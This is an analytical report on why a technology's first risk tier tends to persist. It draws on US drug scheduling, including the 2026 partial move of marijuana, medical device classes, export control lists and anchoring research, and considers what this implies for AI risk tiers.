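# Why the first risk classification of a technology tends to last, and what that means for AI

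## What a risk tier is, and when it counts as stuck

Governments regulate many risky products by sorting them into a few categories and attaching legal duties to each. The United States does this with drugs, medical devices and exports, and lawmakers and companies have begun to do it with artificial intelligence. A product's first category often stays in force for decades, sometimes long after the evidence about the product has changed.

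Marijuana is the best-known American case. Congress put it in Schedule I, the strictest of five federal drug categories, when it passed the Controlled Substances Act in 1970. In August 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which evaluates the science for scheduling decisions, concluded that marijuana belonged in the less strict Schedule III. No marijuana was moved until 28 April 2026, when the Drug Enforcement Administration's final rule, *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), put marijuana in products approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and marijuana covered by a state medical licence in Schedule III. The rest remains in Schedule I. *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reports that the parties to a hearing on moving the rest filed their final briefs in early November 2026, and that the judge had yet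 to decide.

### What a tier does

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo on advanced AI, describes tiers as categories that settle in advance which safeguards a system needs at each level of expected harm. The older classification systems also use criteria other than expected harm, so this report defines a risk tier slightly more broadly, as a category that fixes which legal duties or safeguards apply to everything in it.

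With tiers, nobody has to work out the duties separately for each product. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), nearly all the obligations and penalties in the Act depend on a drug's tier. Other laws can depend on it too. Section 280E of the tax code denies deductions to businesses that traffic in Schedule I or II drugs, so when state-licensed medical marijuana was moved out of those schedules in April 2026, the rule stopped applying to its sellers without any change to tax law.

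A risk-tier system has three parts, and officials can change any one without changing the others. The criteria are the conditions an item must meet to belong in a tier. The assignment is the decision to put a particular item in a tier. The duties are what people must or may not do with an item in that tier.

Marijuana has seen all three kinds of change. Health regulators adopted a new standard for judging whether marijuana has a medical use, which changed how officials apply the criteria. Opponents tried to attack that standard at the hearing, and a government lawyer replied that they could not do so there, according to Law360's *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's Standard*. The assignment changed in April 2026, when the acting attorney general used a treaty provision that allows a scheduling order without the usual findings. His order did not formally depend on the criteria,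 though he chose the schedule closest to what the Department of Health and Human Services had found. The same rule changed the duties. Only certain drugs in Schedules III to V need a permit for import or export, and the Drug Enforcement Administration added the newly moved marijuana products to that group to keep the United States in compliance with a 1961 drug treaty.

A fourth move, easy to miss when counting changes, is to change the definition of the item. In 2018 Congress removed hemp from the legal definition of marijuana, defining hemp as cannabis with no more than 0.3 percent delta-9-THC, the main intoxicant, by dry weight. This took many cannabidiol products out of Schedule I without any agency reclassifying them. Since 12 November 2026 the limit has covered total THC, which is stricter, so some of those products can return to Schedule I.

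### Three older systems

Two of the three systems in the table each use a single ranked set of tiers. Export control uses separate lists, one for military goods and one for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The device row draws on the FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification*.

| System | Who assigns | On what criteria | With what consequence |
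|---|---|---|---|
| Drug schedules I to V | Congress by statute, or the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) by rule, normally after an HHS evaluation | Accepted medical use, potential for abuse, risk of dependence | Rules on registration, prescriptions, records and security, plus criminal penalties. Schedule I drugs are lawful only in federally approved research |
| Medical device classes I to III | The FDA. New types of device start in Class III by default | Risk to the patient or user, and the controls needed to assure safety and effectiveness | General rules for Class I, usually extra device-specific rules for Class II, and normally approval before sale for Class III |
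| Export lists: the US Munitions List and the Commerce Control List | The State Department for military items, the Commerce Department for dual-use items | Military or intelligence advantage for the first list; for the second, mainly national security, weapons proliferation and foreign policy | A State Department licence for most military exports. For dual-use items, the need for a Commerce licence depends on the item, destination, user and purpose |

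AI tiers follow the same pattern, sorting systems by their use, the computing power used to train them, or their dangerous abilities. Caputo and colleagues recommend that developers classify each system repeatedly, from before training until after release.

In these systems, a first classification may reflect a careful judgment, a political one or no judgment at all. Congress placed the original drugs in schedules by statute, which didn't require a scientific finding. The FDA automatically puts every new type of device in Class III, and the maker of a low-risk or moderate-risk device can then ask for a lower class.

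### When a tier is sticky

A usable definition of "stuck" has to compare the tier in force with the tier the evidence would support now, because a tier can last a long time and still fit the evidence. The 1970 Act that put marijuana in Schedule I also put heroin there, and few people think the evidence has since undermined heroin's placement.

Write T(first) for the tier an item got at its initial classification and T(now) for the tier in force today. Write F(evidence now) for the fresh assignment, meaning the tier the item would get if officials classified it today, on today's evidence, under the same criteria. A tier is sticky when both of these hold:

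T(now) = T(first)

F(evidence now) ≠ T(now)

The fresh assignment can be stricter or looser than the tier in force, so an underrated hazard that stays in a lax tier counts as stuck, just as an overrated one in a strict tier does. The fresh assignment must use the same criteria as the original, because otherwise any change in official standards would look like a change in the evidence.

Marijuana is a rare case in which a government department has written down how it would classify a drug afresh. In its 2023 evaluation, HHS compared marijuana with other drugs on measures such as emergency visits, overdose deaths and diagnoses of serious substance use disorder. Marijuana ranked among the lowest on many of these measures, while heroin, oxycodone and cocaine typically ranked highest. HHS accepted that nonmedical use was very common (30 percent of the users surveyed reported it on 20 or more days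 a month) but found fewer serious consequences than for drugs in Schedules I and II. The partial move came two years and eight months after HHS's letter, and unlicensed marijuana still hasn't been moved.

The opponents at the hearing have a point, though. Accepted medical use is the key difference between Schedule I and Schedule II, and HHS judged it by the new standard. If the old standard, applied to the evidence of 2023, would have kept marijuana in Schedule I, then the gap came from the revised test and not from new evidence, and marijuana was not sticky in the strict sense before the revision. Its tier was undoubtedly long-lived, but whether it was sticky depends partly on which test for medical use counts as "the same criteria".

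Three other situations resemble stickiness and need different remedies.

A tier is stable and still correct when T(now) = T(first) and a fresh assignment would give the same tier. Heroin is the natural example. Reviewing it again would take effort and leave its tier unchanged.

A tier can also rest on criteria that were wrong from the start. A fresh assignment would then match the tier in force, because officials would apply the same bad criteria again. For example, someone who thinks drug schedules should rank drugs by harm could object that, as HHS noted, the order of drugs by measured harm does not consistently match their schedules. Cocaine is in Schedule II because it has an accepted medical use. An unapproved chemical imitation of a Schedule II drug is treated as Schedule I if sold for human consumption, so the law can restrict the copy more tightly than the original. These are objections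 to the criteria and don't show that any assignment is out of date. Reclassifying drugs one at a time would not resolve them.

Finally, officials may leave a tier in force but not apply it. Forty states have legalised medical marijuana, and the Congressional Research Service describes how federal authorities have sometimes not enforced the Act against conduct that state law permits, partly because Congress restricted funding for that enforcement. This changes what happens to people but not T(now), because the federal controls remain law. A later administration can enforce them, and consequences that need no prosecutor, such as the tax rule, still apply. Conversely, an entry can stay in the federal code after its control has lapsed. Benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, two relatives of fentanyl, came under temporary control in 1985. The control lapsed in 1986, but the DEA did not remove the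 entries until 2010. During those 24 years the entries had no legal force, so they were not a sticky tier.

### Three invented items

Made-up cases are useful for checking the definition because the evidence in them can be exact.

Suppose regulators put a sedative in the strictest tier because trials found a high potential for abuse and no medical benefit. If new trials thirty years later find the same, a fresh assignment would agree with the old one, so the tier is not sticky. Now suppose the regulators never looked at the original trials, which supported a middle tier, and put the drug in the strictest tier by default. The evidence still has not changed in thirty years, but the tier has been sticky since the first day. The definition therefore includes first classifications that were mistaken when officials made them, as well as those that later evidence overtook. It also includes a harmless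 new device on the day it enters Class III, which seems unfair to the FDA. Reports of a sticky tier should therefore also state how long the gap between the assigned tier and the tier the evidence supports has lasted.

The second item, a bone implant, starts in the strictest class because no one knows how it wears. Ten years of patient records then show that it rarely fails. The criteria would now put it in the middle class, but it stays in the strictest one. This is a clear example of a sticky tier. A tier can also be sticky in the other direction, when an implant starts in the lowest class and stays there even after it turns out to fracture.

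The third item is an infrared sensor whose use has changed. When officials put it on a military list, only missile makers bought it. Twenty years later, the same sensor is in millions of cars. Whether the listing is sticky depends on the criteria. If they refer to who uses an item or how widely it is sold, a fresh assignment would take the sensor off the list, so the listing is sticky. If they refer only to technical performance, such as resolution, the sensor still meets them and a fresh assignment would keep it on the list, so the listing is not sticky. Anyone who finds that result absurd should argue for different criteria. Changes of use cause many disputes in which one side says that a tier is out of date and the other says, correctly, that the item still meets every condition for it.

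### Why few reclassifications prove little

The rate at which items change tier doesn't show how sticky the tiers are. Suppose officials reclassify 20 of the 1,000 items on a list over ten years, a rate of 2 percent. If new evidence supported a different tier for only those 20, and officials moved each to the right one, no tier is sticky. But if the evidence supported a different tier for 200 items, the tiers of the other 180 are sticky, or 90 percent of those that should have changed.

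The relevant measure is the share of items still in their first tier, among those that would be placed in a different tier on today's evidence. Both the numerator and the denominator depend on F(evidence now), which regulators seldom work out for items that nobody has asked them to review. Records of completed decisions don't supply this information. *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (2026), a post on the blog Bureaucracy Times, describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The audit examined 208 substances on which the DEA acted between 2020 and 2025. The DEA needed an HHS evaluation for 95 of them, and its decision matched the HHS recommendation in all 84 cases that had reached a final decision. That match rate leaves out every drug that no one put forward, and it doesn't measure waiting time. For xylazine, a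 veterinary sedative that has spread into the street drug supply, the recommendation alone took three years.

Sometimes the fresh assignment is uncertain. Bureaucracy Times also reports that the FDA has never written down what "potential for abuse" means, although the phrase is central to the drug criteria, and that FDA officials said this caused difficulty with substances unlike any already on the schedules, such as xylazine. Angell reports that the DEA maintains the gaps the auditors found do not undermine its marijuana proposal. Even so, two competent reviewers with the same data could put an unfamiliar drug in neighbouring schedules. A one-tier gap between such a drug's current schedule and its fresh assignment is therefore weak evidence that the classification is stuck, because the gap may reflect only a difference of professional opinion.

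## How often tiers have changed

In a typical year, officials move fewer than one in two hundred drugs to a different tier, and the same is true of medical devices. Export-control officials have moved items in large batches, which makes a yearly rate much harder to work out. The three systems keep different kinds of records, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

### Medical devices

The best records of tier changes are for medical devices, because Congress has required the FDA since 2012 to publish a yearly count of the devices it reclassifies. The table in the FDA's *Reclassification* has 43 entries for 2013 to 2025. In 33 of them the FDA moved a device down from Class III, and in 10 it moved a device up.

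| Year | Down | Up |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3 | 0 |
| 2014 | 4 | 1 |
| 2015 | 3 | 0 |
| 2016 | 10 | 2 |
| 2017 | 0 | 2 |
| 2018 | 3 | 0 |
| 2019 | 1 | 0 |
| 2020 | 1 | 0 |
| 2021 | 3 | 5 |
| 2022 and 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 | 3 | 0 |

Some of these entries are variants of the same device. Blood lancets account for four of the five upward moves in 2021, and aids for cardiopulmonary resuscitation account for three of the downward moves in 2016. Grouping entries that share a regulation leaves 35 device types, of which 29 moved down and 6 moved up.

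The FDA puts the number of generic device types at about 1,700. The yearly rate is therefore

35 moves ÷ 13 years ÷ 1,700 types ≈ 0.16 percent,

or about one type in 600 each year. Counting all 43 entries separately would raise it only to 0.19 percent.

Changes were rare on average, but much less so in Class III, the strictest class. The FDA estimates that about a tenth of devices are in Class III, which would be some 170 types. If so, the agency moved about one in six Class III types down, at least in part, over the thirteen years. About one in 250 types in Class I or II moved up over the same period.

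The Class III rate is unlikely to last, however. Many of the early downward moves came from a one-time effort to clear a backlog of old high-risk devices, and 28 of the 43 entries date from the first six years. By contrast, seven of the eight downward moves since 2021 involved laboratory tests for hepatitis B, hepatitis C or cytomegalovirus.

The upward moves include sunlamps, internal surgical staplers and surgical mesh implanted through the vagina to repair pelvic organ prolapse. No entry records a move from Class II to Class I, though the law allows one.

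Several of the downward moves covered only part of a device type. In six entries, the type was split between two classes depending on its technology or the condition it treats, as with electroconvulsive therapy machines. In a seventh, the FDA moved single-use internal condoms down but left multiple-use ones in Class III. A count of moves gives these the same weight as moves of a whole type.

The table also leaves out De Novo requests, which manufacturers use to get new types of device out of the default Class III. The FDA grants dozens a year, so including them would raise the rate several times over. Although each grant moves a device to a lower class, it is usually the FDA's first judgment of the device's class, so it is poor evidence of how readily the agency revises its judgments.

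The rate also depends on both how willing the FDA is to reclassify devices and how often others ask it to. The agency may act on its own initiative or on a petition, and the table lists only completed reclassifications. Three a year could mean that the FDA granted all three petitions it received, or only three of many. Petitions are also more likely for some devices than for others. A manufacturer with good safety data and a costly approval process ahead of it has a reason to file, while nobody may have a reason to pay for a petition about an obsolete device.

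### Drugs

The federal schedules contain about 400 controlled substances, roughly 150 of them in Schedule I, if a class of substances counts as one entry. The count depends heavily on this rule. In 2018 the DEA placed a class of fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I by a single order, and Bureaucracy Times' *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years* (2026) puts the number of possible chemicals in that class at up to 24 million.

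Drug scheduling has no equivalent of the FDA's table, so moves have to be counted from individual orders and statutes. Counting only the best-known moves since 1970 gives a minimum.

| Direction | Drugs and years | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Amphetamine, methamphetamine, methylphenidate, phenmetrazine (1971); amobarbital, pentobarbital, secobarbital (1973); phencyclidine (1978); methaqualone (1984); glutethimide (1991); buprenorphine (2002); hydrocodone combination products (2014) | 12 |
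| Down to another schedule | Sufentanil (1984); buprenorphine (1985); dronabinol capsules (1986 and 1999); alfentanil (1987); levo-alphacetylmethadol (1993); dronabinol solution (2017); the cannabidiol medicine Epidiolex (2018); approved and state-licensed medical marijuana (2026) | 9 |
| Off the schedules | Naloxegol, ioflupane (2015); naldemedine (2017); Epidiolex (2020); samidorphan (2021); fenfluramine (2022) | 6 |

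These 27 moves in 56 years come to about one every two years, or 0.12 percent a year for 400 substances. The true rate is higher, because the list is surely incomplete and the schedules were shorter in the early decades. But even three times as many moves would give only 0.36 percent a year, so drugs are rarely reclassified.

Seven of the moves took something out of Schedule I. Only three of those moved a whole substance: sufentanil and alfentanil, both surgical painkillers, and levo-alphacetylmethadol, a treatment for opioid addiction. The other four moved particular products. For instance, the DEA put capsules of dronabinol, a synthetic form of THC, in Schedule II in 1986 but left THC itself in Schedule I. The 2026 marijuana rule was also partial, and according to the Federal Register, the same limits apply to marijuana extracts and plant-derived THC. Someone who counted substance names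 would still record marijuana as having left Schedule I.

In all six exits from Schedule I before 2026, the FDA had approved a medicine containing the drug. This fits the DEA's reading of the law. Kreit (2026) notes in *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act* that the Act does not define its criteria for Schedule I and that the DEA has long interpreted them strictly. From 1992 the agency used a five-part test of accepted medical use. According to Bureaucracy Times' *A Public Hearing Got Stayed for a Year While Nobody Could Agree* (2026), the test generally required something close to FDA approval.

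The state-licensed part of the 2026 rule is the first exception on the list. A drug can pass the health department's newer test if it is in widespread medical use under state programmes and that use has some credible scientific support. The Justice Department concluded in April 2024 that passing this test is enough. If that interpretation stands, drugs could leave Schedule I without FDA approval, and the rate at which they have left since 1970 would be a poor guide to the future.

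### The 2026 audit of drug scheduling

On 23 September 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a report on drug scheduling that called for better policies on how agencies evaluate substances (Angell, 2026, *Federal Watchdog Agency Says Drug Scheduling Process Has 'Gaps'*). Of the 208 substances on which the DEA acted between 2020 and 2025, 113 did not require an evaluation by the health department. The law allows the DEA to issue temporary emergency orders, and orders that carry out a drug treaty, without that evaluation.

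The total of 208, or about 35 substances a year, includes first entries, moves and removals. Only three of the moves in the table above fall in those six years. Even if the table omits some, most of the DEA's scheduling work in that period must have been something other than moving drugs from one schedule to another.

Much of the scheduling activity consists of adding substances. The Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026) describes a case from after the audited period. On 1 July 2026, the DEA announced that it intended to place 7-OH, a chemical found in the kratom plant, and three related substances temporarily in Schedule I. This would add four entries to the strictest tier without revising any existing ones.

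Officials can also spend years on a tier without changing it. The 2018 fentanyl order was meant to last two years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances*, the DEA did not begin permanent scheduling of the whole class, probably because it includes thousands of chemicals and the effects of many are unknown. Congress instead extended the order several times, and in July 2025 passed a law making the control permanent. The class was still in Schedule I after seven years, so it does not count as a reclassification.

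In the audit, the DEA's decision matched the health department's recommendation in all 84 cases that reached a final rule. *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers* (Marks, 2025) argues that law enforcement officials have taken over scheduling powers that Congress reserved for health officials. The audit conflicts with that argument less than it seems to, partly because the law itself produces some of the agreement. Under the Justice Department's 2024 opinion, according to Bureaucracy Times, a health recommendation binds the DEA until it opens formal rulemaking and receives "significant deference" after that. The DEA can also disagree by delaying, and the 84 matches exclude stalled cases. Eleven of the 95 cases that needed an evaluation had no final rule. The DEA had still not finished its own review of xylazine by spring 2026.

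The auditors were more critical of how the agencies work. *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026), published by The Drug Report, which opposes rescheduling marijuana, quotes their finding that the DEA has no policies or procedures for how staff evaluate or schedule substances. The FDA also has none for how its staff evaluate substances or develop recommendations. Its officials told the auditors that they rely on "professional judgment", and new staff learn the analysis from colleagues. The FDA's agreement with the National Institute on Drug Abuse on how the two consult each other is more than forty years old and refers to FDA offices that no longer exist.

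The GAO warned that these gaps could make future decisions inconsistent, and the agencies accepted its recommendations. The GAO did not find that any particular drug was in the wrong schedule. The judge in the marijuana hearing paused the case to consider the report, although *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* (Hasse, 2026) points out that the GAO made no finding about cannabis.

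It is also hard to say whether one move every two years is too few, because the FDA has no written account of how it weighs the evidence, and without one an outsider cannot reliably work out which tier each drug would get if it were assessed again. The FDA argues that each evaluation is too individual for a written policy to fit. That may be true, but it means nobody can extend the agency's reasoning to the drugs it hasn't reviewed.

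### Export lists

A yearly rate per item can't be calculated for exports because the lists have no fixed number of items. An entry describes a kind of product, often by its technical performance, and a single line on parts for military aircraft can cover thousands of components. Officials who rewrite that line may move all of those components at once.

The 21 categories of the US Munitions List can serve as a crude unit of change. Between October 2013 and March 2020, the State Department rewrote all 21 and transferred many less sensitive items, especially parts and components, to the Commerce Department's list. That is about three categories a year, or 15 percent of the list. The rewrite averages 2 percent a year over the half-century since Congress passed the Arms Export Control Act in 1976.

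Both figures are far above the rates for drugs and devices, but they measure something different. Rewriting a category does not move everything in it, and many items stayed on the military list. Many of the items that did move still need a Commerce licence for most destinations. Reforms like this one may be rare, but export officials moved a great many products in it, so an exporter's chance of seeing a product change lists depended heavily on the year.

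### Which way the moves run

Among devices, 33 entries moved to a lower tier and 10 to a higher one. The export reform also moved items mostly down, from the military list to the less strict one, though Congress had moved commercial satellites onto the military list in 1999.

The record for drugs is more mixed. The minimum count has 12 upward moves and 15 downward ones, including removals. Ten of the upward moves date from 1991 or earlier, when officials were tightening controls on stimulants and sedatives that doctors already prescribed. All nine moves since 2015 were downward. Most of these concerned a single medicine each, and only the partial move of marijuana affected a widely used drug.

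Since 2015, the DEA and Congress have added many new substances directly to Schedule I. These additions are first classifications, so they do not appear in a count of moves, which on its own would suggest that drug control has been loosening over that period.

Tiers have moved down more often than up, which has at least two possible explanations. New devices start in Class III and new street drugs often enter Schedule I by emergency order, so first tiers may be too strict more often than too lax. Or first tiers may be too strict and too lax equally often, but companies may push harder to correct the strict ones because those cost them money. The counts fit both explanations equally well because they include only the tiers that someone managed to change.

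## Anchoring: how a first judgment pulls later ones

Officials who review a technology's risk tier almost always know its current tier. Psychologists have found that considering a number can pull a person's estimate towards it, even when the number carries no information, an effect they call anchoring. If regulators are as prone to anchoring as people in experiments are, a mistaken first classification could distort the later reviews meant to correct it.

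### The experiments

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports the best-known demonstration of anchoring. Participants estimated percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that were African countries. They first watched the experimenters spin a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. They then said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number and gave their own estimate. On the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25 percent among people whose number was 10 and 45 percent among people whose number was 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

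The anchoring index measures the strength of the pull. It divides the difference between the two groups' estimates by the difference between their anchors:

(45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 would mean that people ignored the wheel, and an index of 1 would mean that their estimates moved as much as the number on the wheel did.

People can also anchor on their own first steps. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250. Other students saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median answer was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. A reviewer who reads a long file from the beginning could make the same kind of mistake.

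Anchoring affects experts too. Northcraft and Neale (1987) had students and estate agents tour and appraise a house, and varied the listing price they were given. Both groups' appraisals rose with the listing price. A later field experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an anchoring index of 67 percent for professional agents. But a listing price usually reflects the opinion of someone who knows the house, so an agent may be right to give it some weight.

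Englich, Mussweiler and Strack ruled out that defence in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). In one experiment (described in detail in Englich's *Blind or Biased?*, 2006), practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and the instructions described the number as random. Those who saw the higher demand gave longer sentences. In another experiment, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by rolling dice that the researchers had loaded to give three or nine. Those who rolled the higher number again gave longer sentences, although 79 percent of the participants called the number irrelevant to their decision.

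These experiments were small, with 39 people in the first and 52 in the second, but the wider legal literature also shows anchoring. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. On average, answers from people who saw a high anchor and people who saw a low one differed by 0.91 standard deviations, or 0.62 after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished. The gap was 0.84 for legal professionals and 0.94 for laypeople, a difference that could be due to chance.

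### Replications and failures

Anchoring has replicated better than many findings in psychology. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* retested 13 psychological effects in 36 samples with 6,344 participants. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes that study's anchoring results as robust. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which stayed large after a correction for publication bias. But the effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number or participants had incentives to be accurate.

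*On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2019) used that combination and is one of the clearest failures. In the experiment, 316 people rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price of up to €9.90. They said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, then named the lowest price they would accept. Each extra euro on the dice raised that lowest price by about 2 cents, which is indistinguishable from zero. The top of the confidence interval was 14 cents, well below the 36 cents expected from the wheel of fortune result.

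Yoon and Fong (2019) got a different result from a similar procedure in *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*. In their pilot study, 141 students drew a price between 0 and 99 dollars from a deck of cards, and each extra dollar on the card raised what they would pay by about 20 cents. The goods may explain some of the difference, since most people have some idea what a bottle of wine is worth, but fewer have a firm view on the price of a humidifier or a Bluetooth keyboard. The larger range of prices may matter too. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found that more extreme anchors had stronger effects and that people who felt they knew more about a subject were less affected.

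The more surprising claims about anchoring have held up less well. Two large replication attempts recorded in FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring* found no effect from anchors shown too briefly for people to notice. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about numbers that people happen to see nearby, but accepts the ordinary anchoring effect.

Reviewers have to consider a technology's current risk tier, and it looks like somebody's informed judgment. *Anchoring in economics*, which combined 53 studies of how people value goods, found stronger effects when the anchors were not random. A current tier is not random, so it should influence reviewers more than a random anchor would, but part of that influence may be justified.

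### Three other reasons to stay with the first tier

A reviewer may stay close to the first tier because it is evidence. If experts chose it after careful trials, it is a justified prior belief, and it should take good new data to outweigh it. The weight it deserves depends on how officials chose it, so the original drug schedules and the FDA's default Class III deserve less weight than the result of a full review.

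Status quo bias is a preference for whatever is already in place. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, asked people how they would invest an inheritance. People were more likely to choose an investment when they were told the money was already in it. They found a similar pattern in real choices of health insurance at Harvard, where long-serving employees were more likely than new ones to be in the older plans.

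Officials may also keep a tier because of precedent. The law may require them to defer to an earlier decision, companies may have relied on it, or officials may want to treat similar products alike. For example, the law requires much of the DEA's deference to the health department, though their steady agreement could look like anchoring on the department's recommendation.

Anchoring changes what a reviewer thinks the evidence supports, while status quo bias and precedent can change the decision without changing that judgment. For example, an official might believe that a drug belongs in Schedule III and still vote to keep it in Schedule I.

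A lottery could separate all four. Suppose officials draw a tier at random for a new chemical, tell the reviewers that they did so, and never bring the tier into force. They then ask the reviewers which tier the evidence supports. Reviewers who use only information would ignore the draw. There is no existing arrangement to prefer and no earlier decision to follow, so if the reviewers who drew Schedule I recommend stricter tiers than those who drew Schedule V, the cause is anchoring. (It need not be foolish. Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, argues that anchoring can be a reasonable response to limited mental resources.)

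The dice experiment was close to this test, but with prison sentences instead of risk tiers. Real classification systems rarely allow such a clean test. The FDA's default comes nearest, because placing a device in Class III by default carries no information about that particular device. But the default also has legal force, and the manufacturer has to make the case for leaving it, so a device may stay in Class III for reasons unrelated to anchoring.

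### From one person to an agency

For anchoring to explain why risk tiers tend to last, individuals must anchor, experts must do so too, their members' bias must carry over into agencies' decisions, and the effect must last for years.

There is strong evidence that a first judgment pulls later ones, even on political questions where people already have opinions. *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect* describes an experiment in which a proposed figure swayed Swiss students' answers about how many immigrants the country should admit, whatever the students' politics.

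The second premise has good support from studies of judges and some from medicine, where Brewer and colleagues (2007) found that numerical anchors affected doctors' estimates of how likely a patient was to have a condition. Of these studies, that one is the closest to risk assessment. None of them tested regulators or an expert panel choosing a tier, and applying findings about judges to regulators is a large extrapolation. Participants in these experiments gave a number after reading a short case, whereas a drug reviewer chooses a category under written criteria, often after months with the data, and presumably knows the subject far better than the students knew humidifiers. More knowledge correlated with less anchoring in the metastudy, but may not have caused it.

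For the third premise, much depends on whether the members of an agency share an anchor. Suppose that risk is a number, and write F for the risk that the evidence supports, A for the risk implied by the current tier, and a for the anchoring index. Reviewer i's estimate is then

estimate(i) = F + a × (A − F) + error(i)

Averaging many reviewers' estimates cancels most of their individual errors, but it does not reduce a × (A − F), however large the committee is, because all the reviewers know the current tier.

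Besides averaging opinions, agencies hold hearings, where an opponent can propose a different tier and so give the decision-maker a second anchor. Lawyers can do the same in court, with mixed results. In studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, Bystranowski and colleagues found an average effect of 0.63 standard deviations for a single anchor and 0.40 when there was a competing one. They found no such reduction when comparing high and low anchors, but few studies had tested this. Trading may also change people's judgments. In the wine experiment, participants who traded in the same group ended up with more similar valuations. But the dice had no effect to begin with, so the experiment can't show whether groups remove anchoring.

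The fourth premise is the weakest. Most experiments measure anchoring within minutes. In Yoon and Fong's main test of whether it lasts, 150 students completed three sessions, the last one four or eight weeks after they had considered a random price. The price still affected their valuations after eight weeks, though less than at first. In earlier studies that Yoon and Fong describe, anchors affected answers to general-knowledge questions a week later, but not if participants had been distracted when they considered the anchor.

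Eight weeks is a long time for a random number to influence people's judgments, but marijuana's first classification had been in force for more than fifty years when the health department recommended a change. Hardly anyone who worked on drug scheduling in 1970 can still have been doing so in 2023, and the staff who replaced them had no first impression from 1970 to carry over.

The argument doesn't require reviewers to remember the first judgment for long, though, because each new reviewer sees the current tier in the file. It depends on whether an anchoring effect of the size seen in experiments, repeated at each review, is enough to keep an item in its tier.

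### How far the pull could hold a tier

An invented example gives a rough answer. Put risk on a scale from 0 to 100, and let the strictest tier cover everything above 70. Officials first rated a drug at 90, and the evidence now supports 60. With the wheel's index of 0.36, reviewers would arrive at

60 + 0.36 × (90 − 60) = 70.8

and the drug would stay in the strictest tier. If they recorded the 70.8 and the next reviewers started from it, those reviewers would get about 64 and move the drug down. But if the file shows only the tier, and everyone takes the tier to mean 90, each review will produce 70.8 again. The drug could stay there indefinitely, even with honest and regular reviews.

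With these numbers, anchoring can keep a drug in the wrong tier only if the evidence puts its risk near the boundary, between about 59 and 70. If the evidence supported 50, the reviewers would arrive at 64.4 and the drug would move at the first review. A higher anchoring index would widen the range, but it would have to be above 0.5 to keep a drug with a risk of 50 in the wrong tier.

Marijuana doesn't look like a borderline case of this kind. The health department's reviewers knew it was in Schedule I, yet in 2023 they recommended moving it past Schedule II to Schedule III. The cannabidiol medicine Epidiolex moved from Schedule I to Schedule V in 2018. Dronabinol capsules fit anchoring better because they moved down one schedule in 1986 and another in 1999, but the DEA may also have been waiting for more experience with the drug. Marijuana's reviewers might have recommended an even less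 restrictive schedule if they hadn't known it was in Schedule I. Even then, anchoring would explain why they stopped at Schedule III, but not why most marijuana is still in Schedule I.

Anchoring plausibly explains where a review begins and why some reviews end one step from there. It may matter most when officials have to pick a number and the evidence doesn't point to one. Bystranowski and colleagues found that legal limits on damages acted as anchors, although only five of the effects they combined concerned such limits. Lawmakers who need a computing threshold for an AI law may likewise start from the figure in an earlier law.

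Anchoring is a poor explanation for delays like those over xylazine and marijuana. It should also hold a tier that is too lax as firmly as one that is too strict, so it can't explain why medical devices move down more often than up. And it can only affect the judgment of someone who looks at the evidence. When nobody has asked for a review, or the studies a review would need don't exist, the tier stays in force without anyone making a second judgment.

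## When a tier blocks the evidence needed to change it

A strict tier can prevent the studies that a review would need. When its rules make research slow and expensive, scientists do less of it. If officials then treat the shortage of research as a reason to keep the tier, the restriction sustains itself, even if the first classification doesn't bias how any reviewer reads the evidence.

Suppose a drug can leave the strictest tier once two adequate trials show that it works. With ordinary access to the drug, researchers complete one such trial every two years, so the drug qualifies after 4 years. But the strictest tier brings licences, secure storage and a limited supply, which slow the researchers to one trial every twenty years. The drug now qualifies after 40 years, although its effects on patients are the same. In general,

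wait in years = trials needed ÷ (trials completed per year × share that succeed)

If only half the trials succeed, the waits double to 8 and 80 years. If the drug doesn't work, it never qualifies, however easy the research is. A long stay in the strictest tier is therefore weak evidence that the tier blocked anything. It helps to know how many trials researchers ran and what they found.

The loop also depends on a burden of proof under which missing research counts against changing the tier. Officials could cut the 40-year wait to 20 years by requiring one trial instead of two, or by making research twice as easy. They could also accept a different kind of evidence, which might end the wait at once.

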